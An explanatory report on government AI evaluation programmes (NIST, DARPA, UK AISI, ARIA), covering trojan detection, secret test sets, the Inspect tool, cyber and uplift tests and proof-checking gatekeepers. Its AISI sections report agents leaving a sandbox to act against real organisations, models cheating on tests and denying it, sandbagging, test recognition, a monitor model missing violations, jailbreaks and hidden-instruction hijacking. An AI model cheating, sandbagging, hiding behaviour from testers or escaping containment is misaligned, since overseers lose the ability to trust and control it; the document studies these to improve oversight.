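**Repair.** Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so late in the programme NIST also tested methods for removing trojans. Its score, called fidelity, is

(share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept).

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it removes 0.8 of the trigger's success and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. SRI scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. For language models, the best entry in the published results scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. NIST's own example program scored 0.45. The first factor counts as 1 for clean models, so an entry can get much of its score by leaving those models unchanged.

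### Defences that looked strong

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was mainly about attackers who change a model's input, rather than the model itself as in TrojAI. For example, a printed patch can make a camera system misread a scene. DARPA funded new defences, as well as shared software for testing them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, is a library of attacks and defences. Armory, from the company Two Six Technologies, runs these attacks against the defences under repeatable conditions.

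Shared testing was necessary because researchers had often overestimated their own defences. Stopping a known attack is easy, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack. In 2020, four researchers including Nicholas Carlini of Google broke thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers had tried to allow for attackers who adapt, but not thoroughly enough. Google's contribution to GARD included a set of deliberately flawed defences on which other researchers could practise finding such mistakes.

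The same problem now affects AI agents. NIST said in March 2026 that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. Any fixed set of attacks, even a secret one, has this weakness. Red teams partly avoid it because they can change their approach when the first attempt fails.

In its current red-team programme, *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA plans to attack autonomous military ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Most earlier experiments took place in simulations or controlled settings. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory might fail in the field because of dust, distance or a changing angle. Real systems also have radios, sensors and human operators, any of which might give an attacker an easier way in.

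In its description of the programme, DARPA gives aims but no results, and says that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Detailed results may never become public, because a list of weaknesses in military vehicles would help an enemy. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the programme had succeeded.

### Can anyone check a secret test?

The same complaint applies, less severely, to all sequestered data. Outsiders cannot find and report wrong labels in NIST's photographs, as they could with a public test. They also cannot repeat the test or judge whether the images resemble those from their own cameras. They have to trust the examiner, and a government examiner may come under political pressure.

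The usual reason for hiding test data is that public tests stop working. Developers train large models on huge amounts of material from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. A high score may then show only that the model remembers them. NIST gives this as a main reason for AITE.

TrojAI showed directly that results on familiar data can mislead. In the February 2021 round, a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, so anyone choosing by public scores alone would have picked the wrong detector.

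Hidden data can leak too, because developers learn a little about them from every score. If a detector is right 80 per cent of the time, its score on a hidden set of 144 models has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 144), or 3.3 percentage points. If a team submits 50 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best will score about 87 or 88 per cent on average, purely by chance. This is a good reason for the four-month rule in face recognition. TrojAI teams could submit about twice a day, so NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to check for this effect. In the round it analysed, detectors did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

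Hiding the test data does not make a test more representative. TrojAI detectors from the December 2020 round generally did poorly on the models from February 2021, even though both rounds used image classifiers. A hidden test measures performance on data like the hidden data, and only the examiner knows exactly what that data is like.

The case for hiding test data is stronger when developers compete for a ranking, and an examiner can do a lot to earn trust without releasing the data. NIST publishes its definitions and test plans, and the 2019 face study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts. For TrojAI, NIST also released the testing software and thousands of labelled models, so outsiders could at least check the method. NIST could also let a second laboratory rerun a sample of the hidden tests and, where privacy allows, publish old test sets once it has replaced them.

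The largest commercial models pose a different problem. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question, so the test is no longer secret from the company that would gain most from seeing it. NIST can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, and it promises to protect models submitted to AITE as controlled government information. But a company may still refuse to hand over a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. In March, NIST (2026) announced a collaboration on evaluations that would meet the needs of both AI developers and the owners of test data.

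## What have the AI safety institutes built?

Britain's AISI built Inspect, a general tool for writing and running evaluations, and released it in May 2024. The tool is general because a frontier model can debug a program, explain a chemical reaction or plan a network attack, and each ability needs its own test. Face recognition programs, by contrast, do one job, so NIST can test hundreds of them in the same way.

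### One task in Inspect

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can search an unfamiliar computer. Inspect is a library for the programming language Python, and a small made-up test could look like this:

```
@task
def hidden_word():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="A file on this computer contains a code word. Find it.",
            target="kingfisher",
            files={"/srv/old/notes.txt": "The code word is kingfisher"},
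        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=5,
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

The **dataset** is the list of tasks. This one has a single task, with an instruction, the right answer and a file to plant. A real dataset may have hundreds.

The **sandbox** is an isolated environment where the model can act without affecting the testers' own machines. Here it is a Docker container, which behaves like a small separate computer. Inspect creates the container and copies the file into it.

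The **solver** runs the model. Inspect sends the model the instruction and a list of its tools, in this case only `bash`, which runs typed commands. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that searches every file for the phrase "code word". Inspect runs the command in the container and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to choose its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches 30 messages.

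The **scorer** checks whether "kingfisher" appears in the submitted answer. This is quick but crude, since a model that submitted the entire disk would also pass. When answers have no single correct wording, testers can have a second language model grade them, but then that model's mistakes affect the score.

Inspect repeats the task five times because a model may act differently each time. If the model finds the word in four of the five attempts, its average success rate is 80 per cent, and it has also succeeded at least once. The average matters more to a company that wants to rely on the model for work, while a single success may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying.

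Finally, Inspect saves a **log** of every message, command, output and score. Testers need the log because a score doesn't show whether a model worked out the answer or copied a published solution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on an AISI study of cheating in cyber tests. All five frontier models in the study cheated, and few admitted it when the testers questioned them.

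### Agents that left the test

A sandbox isolates a model only as much as the testers choose. AISI often gives agents access to the live internet during cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

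AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run and reviewed how it designs them, and it was ready to resume most of its testing. The restrictions make the tests safer but may make them less realistic, because an agent that cannot download a tool may fail at a task it could have completed in a real attack.

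The incident also showed that agents sometimes go outside their instructions. They did so in 8 per cent of the runs, although nobody had designed the challenge to measure this.

### A shared library and the statistics behind a score

Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because one worded the instructions differently or allowed more attempts. Inspect Evals, a library that AISI set up with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, reduces this problem by giving everyone the same code. It has well over a hundred evaluations, including tests of coding, scientific knowledge, cyber skills and compliance with harmful requests. AISI wrote some of them, but most are versions of benchmarks from universities and companies.

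Evaluators who share code still need to estimate how much a score can vary by chance. Suppose a model attempts 70 tasks five times each and succeeds in half of the 350 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 350), or 2.7 percentage points. At the other extreme, the model might solve half the tasks every time and the rest never. The repeats would then add no information about how it would do on new tasks of the same kind, and the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 70), or 6.0 points. An 8-point difference between two models that looks convincing with the smaller standard error could easily be due to chance with the larger one.

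*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's method for handling this. A simple version estimates the chance *p* that a model solves a task from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model's ability + effect of the task's category + effect of the individual task.

The program estimates all of these together and gives a range of plausible values for each. It assumes that the effects of individual tasks come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a category with few tasks also draws on data from the others. This helps with the hardest tests, which are scarce because they take a lot of work to write. But the method cannot correct for a poor choice of tasks.

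### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block them or withdraw the model. The time an open model takes to match a closed one is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

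The study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks on specific skills, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It also tested whether models could break into simulated networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran most models on it ten times.

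For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases:

| Open model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
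| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure is a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network falls outside the 4-to-7-month range, so the headline figure applies only to the best open model at the time.

The short tasks give stronger evidence because there are more of them. Only eight are at expert level, though, so one task changes a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

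Open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help if failures are partly bad luck, but not if the model lacks a necessary skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

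The gap may not stay at 4 to 7 months. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and neither open model had matched them. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws found in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

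### Safeguards and persuasion

AISI also attacks the safeguards on closed models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its red team found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions) for every system it had tested. But finding one had become harder. For questions about biological weapons, it took about 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. This kind of evidence shows that one safeguard is better than another, but not that either is good enough.

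Some risks depend on how people respond to a model, so a test has to include people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of them at AISI, reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers compared the opinions of people who had talked to a model with those of a control group. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

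The study's participants had agreed to have these conversations. Most people would probably not spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot outside an experiment, so the effect on an election could be much smaller.

### CAISSI's evaluations and DualChem

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with leading US ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. Agents based on it were also 12 times more likely than those based on the US models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Those models are now old, but the evaluation's design is still useful because it tested security as well as ability. A buyer would not have learned about either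 weakness from a ranking by ability alone.

In October 2026 CAISSI and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate work or to make a weapon. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private. It tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

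If the questions are independent, the standard error of the top score is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points,

so the 95 per cent interval is about 63 to 71 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish the best models from a typical one. But it assumes that the 600 questions are a random sample of the subject, when in fact experts chose them. If questions come in groups of ten on related topics, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.7, and the interval widens to about 61 to 73 per cent.

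Other errors would not appear in either interval:

- Some of the official answers may be wrong.
- The highest of 30 scores is likely to be partly luck.
- A model might do better with a search engine, laboratory software or more time.
- A correct answer may not help anyone make a weapon, because the hard part may be getting the materials or doing the work by hand.

DualChem also compared the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was with whether they answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. They did not, and although they often recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it anyway. This finding may be more useful to developers than the accuracy score, because it points to a fault they can fix.

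### Measuring uplift

A score on DualChem does not directly measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. A model that answers 67 per cent of the questions gives little uplift to someone who could find the same answers in a library, and a model with a lower score might give a lot if it is good at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a first draft of guidance on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

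The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one of them use the model, and compare the results. Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points,

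so the 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from about 0 to 20 points. The model could have made almost no difference.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with just the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect and provides little information about today's models. Because such trials take months to run and analyse, people have nearly always stopped using the tested models by the time the results appear.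 This may be the hardest problem for any guidance on uplift to solve.

### Joint tests between countries

In November 2024, ten governments formed an international network of their AI safety institutes, some of which were still being planned. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run several tests together, mainly to learn whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way.

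The British, American and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 that covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Singapore led the second, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Safeguards held up better in some languages than others. The marks that language models gave the answers also differed from human reviewers' marks more in some languages than others, so an institute that relied on automatic marking could have mistaken a marking error for a difference in safety.

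The third exercise was about agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The members said they were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores. Outside these exercises, Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and red teaming, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation maintains Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit with a purpose similar to Inspect's.

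The institutes' joint tests have contributed more to testing methods than to knowledge of any particular model. The multilingual testing is the most distinctive part, because a company's safety team in San Francisco probably has few people who can judge whether a reply in Telugu is dangerous.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish the letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the extracts in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain"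 but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

A German summary, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), gives some of the figures behind these conclusions:

- At Anthropic, AI models now lead 26 per cent of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
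- About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's internal platform at once. An automatic monitor flagged about 100,000 logs, and people read about 50 of them.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.
- When Astra monitored another model, it missed 19 per cent of known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 per cent.

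The last result is surprising, since more information should help a monitor. Perhaps the written reasoning made the violations sound justified. Whatever the cause, the result is a warning to anyone who plans to use one language model as the trusted monitor of another.

The figures on Anthropic's research came from the company, while the figure on test recognition came from AISI's own evaluations. Inspect can measure what a model does in a test, but not how much of a company's research it does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. According to ai-monitor's summary, companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them.

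### What can an evaluation assure?

If a model breaks into a simulated network and the log shows that it did not cheat, it can break into that network, whatever later tests find. This is weaker evidence that the model could attack a real company, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence, as it is with a red team. Set out like the assurance case for the drone, the safety claim would look something like this:

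If the model failed the test tasks, it cannot carry out a serious network attack, provided that the tasks are no harder than a real attack, the testers drew out as much of the model's ability as an attacker would, the model was trying to succeed, and nobody later gives it better tools.

AISI's evidence for the first premise is fairly good, because a model that cannot break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a similar one with defenders.

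The second premise is weaker. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each try, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten test runs will all fail, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The effort attackers put into designing an attack also matters. In January 2025, the US institute reported on a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, but new attacks from a red team that included AISI staff worked 81 per cent of the time against the same agent.

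AISI has tested the third premise, that the model was trying. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had a red team train some models to do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. A second team, which knew that some of the models were sandbagging but not which ones, could not reliably identify them. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but this sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The result is still encouraging for an institute that only wants to know what a model can do, because it can do the extra training and measure the result, although this requires more access to the model than an ordinary user has.

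Tests of behaviour face a worse problem than tests of ability. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI's concern that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect. Consider a bad case, in which a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers run 1,000 tests:

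| Share of tests the model recognises | Expected harmful runs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 85% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a model recognises 85 per cent of tests, the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, the testers would probably still see the harmful behaviour but think it much rarer than it is. At 99 per cent, they would probably miss it. The calculation assumes that the model recognises tests offering a chance to do harm no more often than other tests. This may be too optimistic, because an obvious chance to do something terrible looks like a test. The calculation is pessimistic in another way, because a model may behave the same even when it recognises a test.

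More realistic tests would help, but each new model may be better at spotting them. The alternative is to watch models doing real work, when there is no test to recognise. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use. AISI cannot do the same without the company's permission, however good its software is.

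## Can publicly funded research give guarantees for large models?

A test score describes only the cases tested, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. Several public programmes are looking for evidence that applies beyond the tests. DARPA wants mathematics that predicts how a generative model will perform on problems it has not been given. Britain's ARIA set out to build AI systems whose actions come with a proof of safety. Neither agency has yet published a guarantee of this kind for a frontier model.

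### Predicting where a model will perform

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what a model is able to do. On the *AIQ* page, DARPA compares current evaluations to quizzes written for people and says there is no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions.

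Scoring can also mislead. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and later research attributed this to the scoring method. Suppose a model passes a task only if it gets all ten digits right. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time passes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the time. At 90 per cent per digit it passes 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it passes 90 per cent of the time. Counting correct digits instead would have shown steady progress.

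The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels.

At the level of single problems, researchers try to predict how a model will do on one problem from how it did on similar ones. One tool that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If a model's score f is 0.9 on problem x, and L is 2, its score is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.8 on any problem within a distance of 0.05, including untested ones. But someone has to prove a value of L, and for large networks the provable values are usually so high that the bound is useless. Distance between questions is also hard to define, since adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the right answer.

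The level of classes concerns whole types of problem, such as logical reasoning, and tasks that combine several types. Suppose a model reads tables correctly 90 per cent of the time and does arithmetic equally reliably. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it will get both right 81 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the figure could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. Even that range assumes that each skill works as well in combination as it does alone, which a theory would have to establish.

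At the level of natural classes, the question is which model design best suits a given class of problems. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two open models, would do better at logical reasoning. A theory that could answer this from the design alone would let engineers choose a design before paying to train a model.

Theory teams derive the mathematical results, and measurement teams test them on real models. DARPA does not let any organisation do both, so no organisation tests its own results.

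For single problems, a prediction should fall within 5 per cent of the measured value. This is easy to achieve if the hidden questions are a random sample from the same set as the visible ones. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the average over 1,000 visible questions would, without any theory, predict the score on another 1,000 to within 4 points (5 per cent of 80) about 97 per cent of the time. A theory is therefore worth having only if it can predict scores on questions of a different kind.

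The software company Kitware leads a measurement team under a $3.7 million contract. It is developing MAGNET, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit, which will run models on large sets of tasks and compare the results with the theorists' predictions. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), MAGNET will also generate difficult problems from outside the original domain, which is the harder test that AIQ needs. Each system will have an "evaluation card" that records its developers' claims and the conditions attached to them, as a sort of contract between the developers and the evaluators.

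Kitware names only one publication, a December 2025 workshop paper on designing such evaluations. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, the first starting in January 2025, so the final evaluation should come around the start of 2028. DARPA has not yet reported a theory that met the 5 per cent target.

Even complete success would give a weaker guarantee than a proof. A theory that correctly predicted an error rate of 20 per cent would help an officer decide whether to use a model, but the officer still wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

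### A gatekeeper that checks proofs

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started from a more ambitious hypothesis: that powerful AI can do valuable work while a separate "gatekeeper" allows only actions that someone, or some other AI, has proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the three parts this needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
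- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

The tools that verify small networks mostly prove facts about a network's outputs. Here the specification is about what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, gives an example, which in words is

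P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The comparison with doing nothing avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway. The limit must also specify a time period. If it applies to each day separately, the risk over a year could be about 3.6 per cent.

Here is a made-up power grid that is simple enough to check by hand. A battery holds up to 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) and currently holds b. Each hour, an AI system decides to generate an amount u, from 0 to 10 MWh, and customers use an unknown amount d. The world model is

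next charge = b + u − d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 3.

The specification requires the charge to stay between 0 and 10. The worst cases are d = 3, which could empty the battery, and d = 0, which could overfill it. A decision is therefore safe if

3 ≤ b + u ≤ 10.

The gatekeeper rejects all other decisions. The AI always has a safe option, which is to generate nothing if b is at least 3 and 3 − b otherwise. So if the charge starts within the limits, it stays there as long as the world model is right. The proof does not depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it would hold even for an AI with a trillion parameters.

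A real grid is far too complicated for this, and its specification would involve probabilities. Dalrymple planned for frontier models to help write the world model and search for the proof. A small, formally verified program would then check the proof, much as Rocq checks the proofs that Claude writes.

### How ARIA changed the plan

The original programme had three strands. The first was to build the mathematical language and the proof checker. The second, on machine learning, was to train AI systems that could use them. The third was to show the method working in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple also hoped that success would persuade the leading countries and companies to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

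ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list shows that 15 were still active in August 2026. ARIA also offered £14.2 million for software to store and check proofs and for tools that help people work with them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Nine teams began work on applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

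In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. It moved the money to the toolkit. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably have selected no team. Claude has since written the proofs for 123 software libraries and for the xv6 kernel, which supports the decision.

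It then cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI of people who choose to use one, and an attacker who has downloaded a powerful model will not install one.

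Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She accepts in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), aims to test whether AI can make formally verified defences practical at scale. Each project works in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building software and proving its key security properties. A red team that has been able to watch the whole process then attacks the software for a week. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the red team because a specification may be incomplete or leave out a real method of attack.

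ARIA has since put £22 million into eight of these projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to start in September 2026, so they could have finished only one full cycle by early December.

The earlier applications work has produced models of real industries, which are a necessary first step. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA has not reported an AI system running a supply chain or a grid under a proved limit on harm.

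Under the first plan, the proofs would have limited the harm that an AI controller could do. The cybersecurity projects instead prove properties of software, some of which AI will have written. Like seL4 on the helicopter, this software could confine an agent, but that would not show that the agent behaves well.

### Who can write the world model?

Suppose a heatwave pushes demand in the imaginary grid to 5 MWh. The battery holds 1 MWh and the AI decides to generate 2 MWh. The gatekeeper approves, because 1 + 2 = 3. The grid then runs 2 MWh short and the power goes out, even though every step of the proof is correct.

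The main objection to the method is that a proof of this kind only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues this in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather researchers worked directly on the threats that concern them.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that holds for every temperature below 50 will hold for the real one. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. In the grid, the operator could allow for demand of up to 5 MWh, and the rule would become 5 ≤ b + u ≤ 10, which still leaves plenty of safe decisions.

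But if the limits are too wide, the gatekeeper will block every decision. Allowing for demand of up to 12 MWh, for example, would change the rule to 12 ≤ b + u ≤ 10, which no decision can satisfy. The method works only where people know enough to choose limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Grid operators have decades of records to help them choose. A proof that a chatbot never manipulates people would seem to need a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and one commenter on Ammann's article asks how anyone would write one.

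Writing the specification can be just as difficult. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Nobody could specify that the program must never set off an unknown bug in a database server on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests, because that would require describing every other system it might affect.

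Supporters reply that engineers can choose problems that avoid this difficulty. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of machines that make DNA. A biosafety board can approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine can reject all others, so a gatekeeper does not have to work out which sequences are dangerous. Checking a sequence against the list is easy, though researchers would have to wait for approval of every harmless new sequence.

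Ammann also suggests checking, while the AI is running, whether observations still fit the world model, and switching to a trusted backup if they don't. A critic replied that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which is worth checking continually. Still, the monitor has to detect a mismatch early enough for the switch to help. In the heatwave, it might detect the unusual demand only after the battery was empty.

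Restricting the method to bounded domains makes it believable but weakens the case for it. The same critic complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it is important. Much of what people want from frontier models, such as research, writing and advice, is open-ended.

A lot depends on how much valuable work falls within domains that people can model. Dalrymple's original plan used a simplified model of the competition between countries and companies. In that model, they might all agree to rely on gatekeepers if doing so delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI and the whole effort took less than 15 years. Power grids, factories and software might well reach that modest target, but competitors would have to be willing to give up most of the other 95 per cent, and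 ARIA no longer expects such an agreement in time.

### Logic around a learned model

DARPA's CLARA programme aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from facts by applying stated rules. Neural networks handle a wide range of problems but are hard to explain, while logical systems can show every step but work poorly on large or messy problems. CLARA's hypothesis is that one system can have the strengths of both.

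In a medical system, for example, a neural network might read a patient's notes and list their illnesses and allergies. A logical program then applies rules such as "never give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it" and recommends a treatment, along with the chain of rules that led to it. A doctor can check each step. But if the network misses 2 per cent of penicillin allergies, the rule does not protect the patients whose allergies were missed, even if the logic is sound.

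Each project can receive up to $2 million, for a first phase of 15 months and an optional second phase of nine months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Some teams will develop the combined methods and release them as open-source software. Others will build a library that lets the different systems work together. The teams will test their work at joint hackathons. Proposals were due in April 2026, so the first phase is unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027.

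### The Alignment Project and debate

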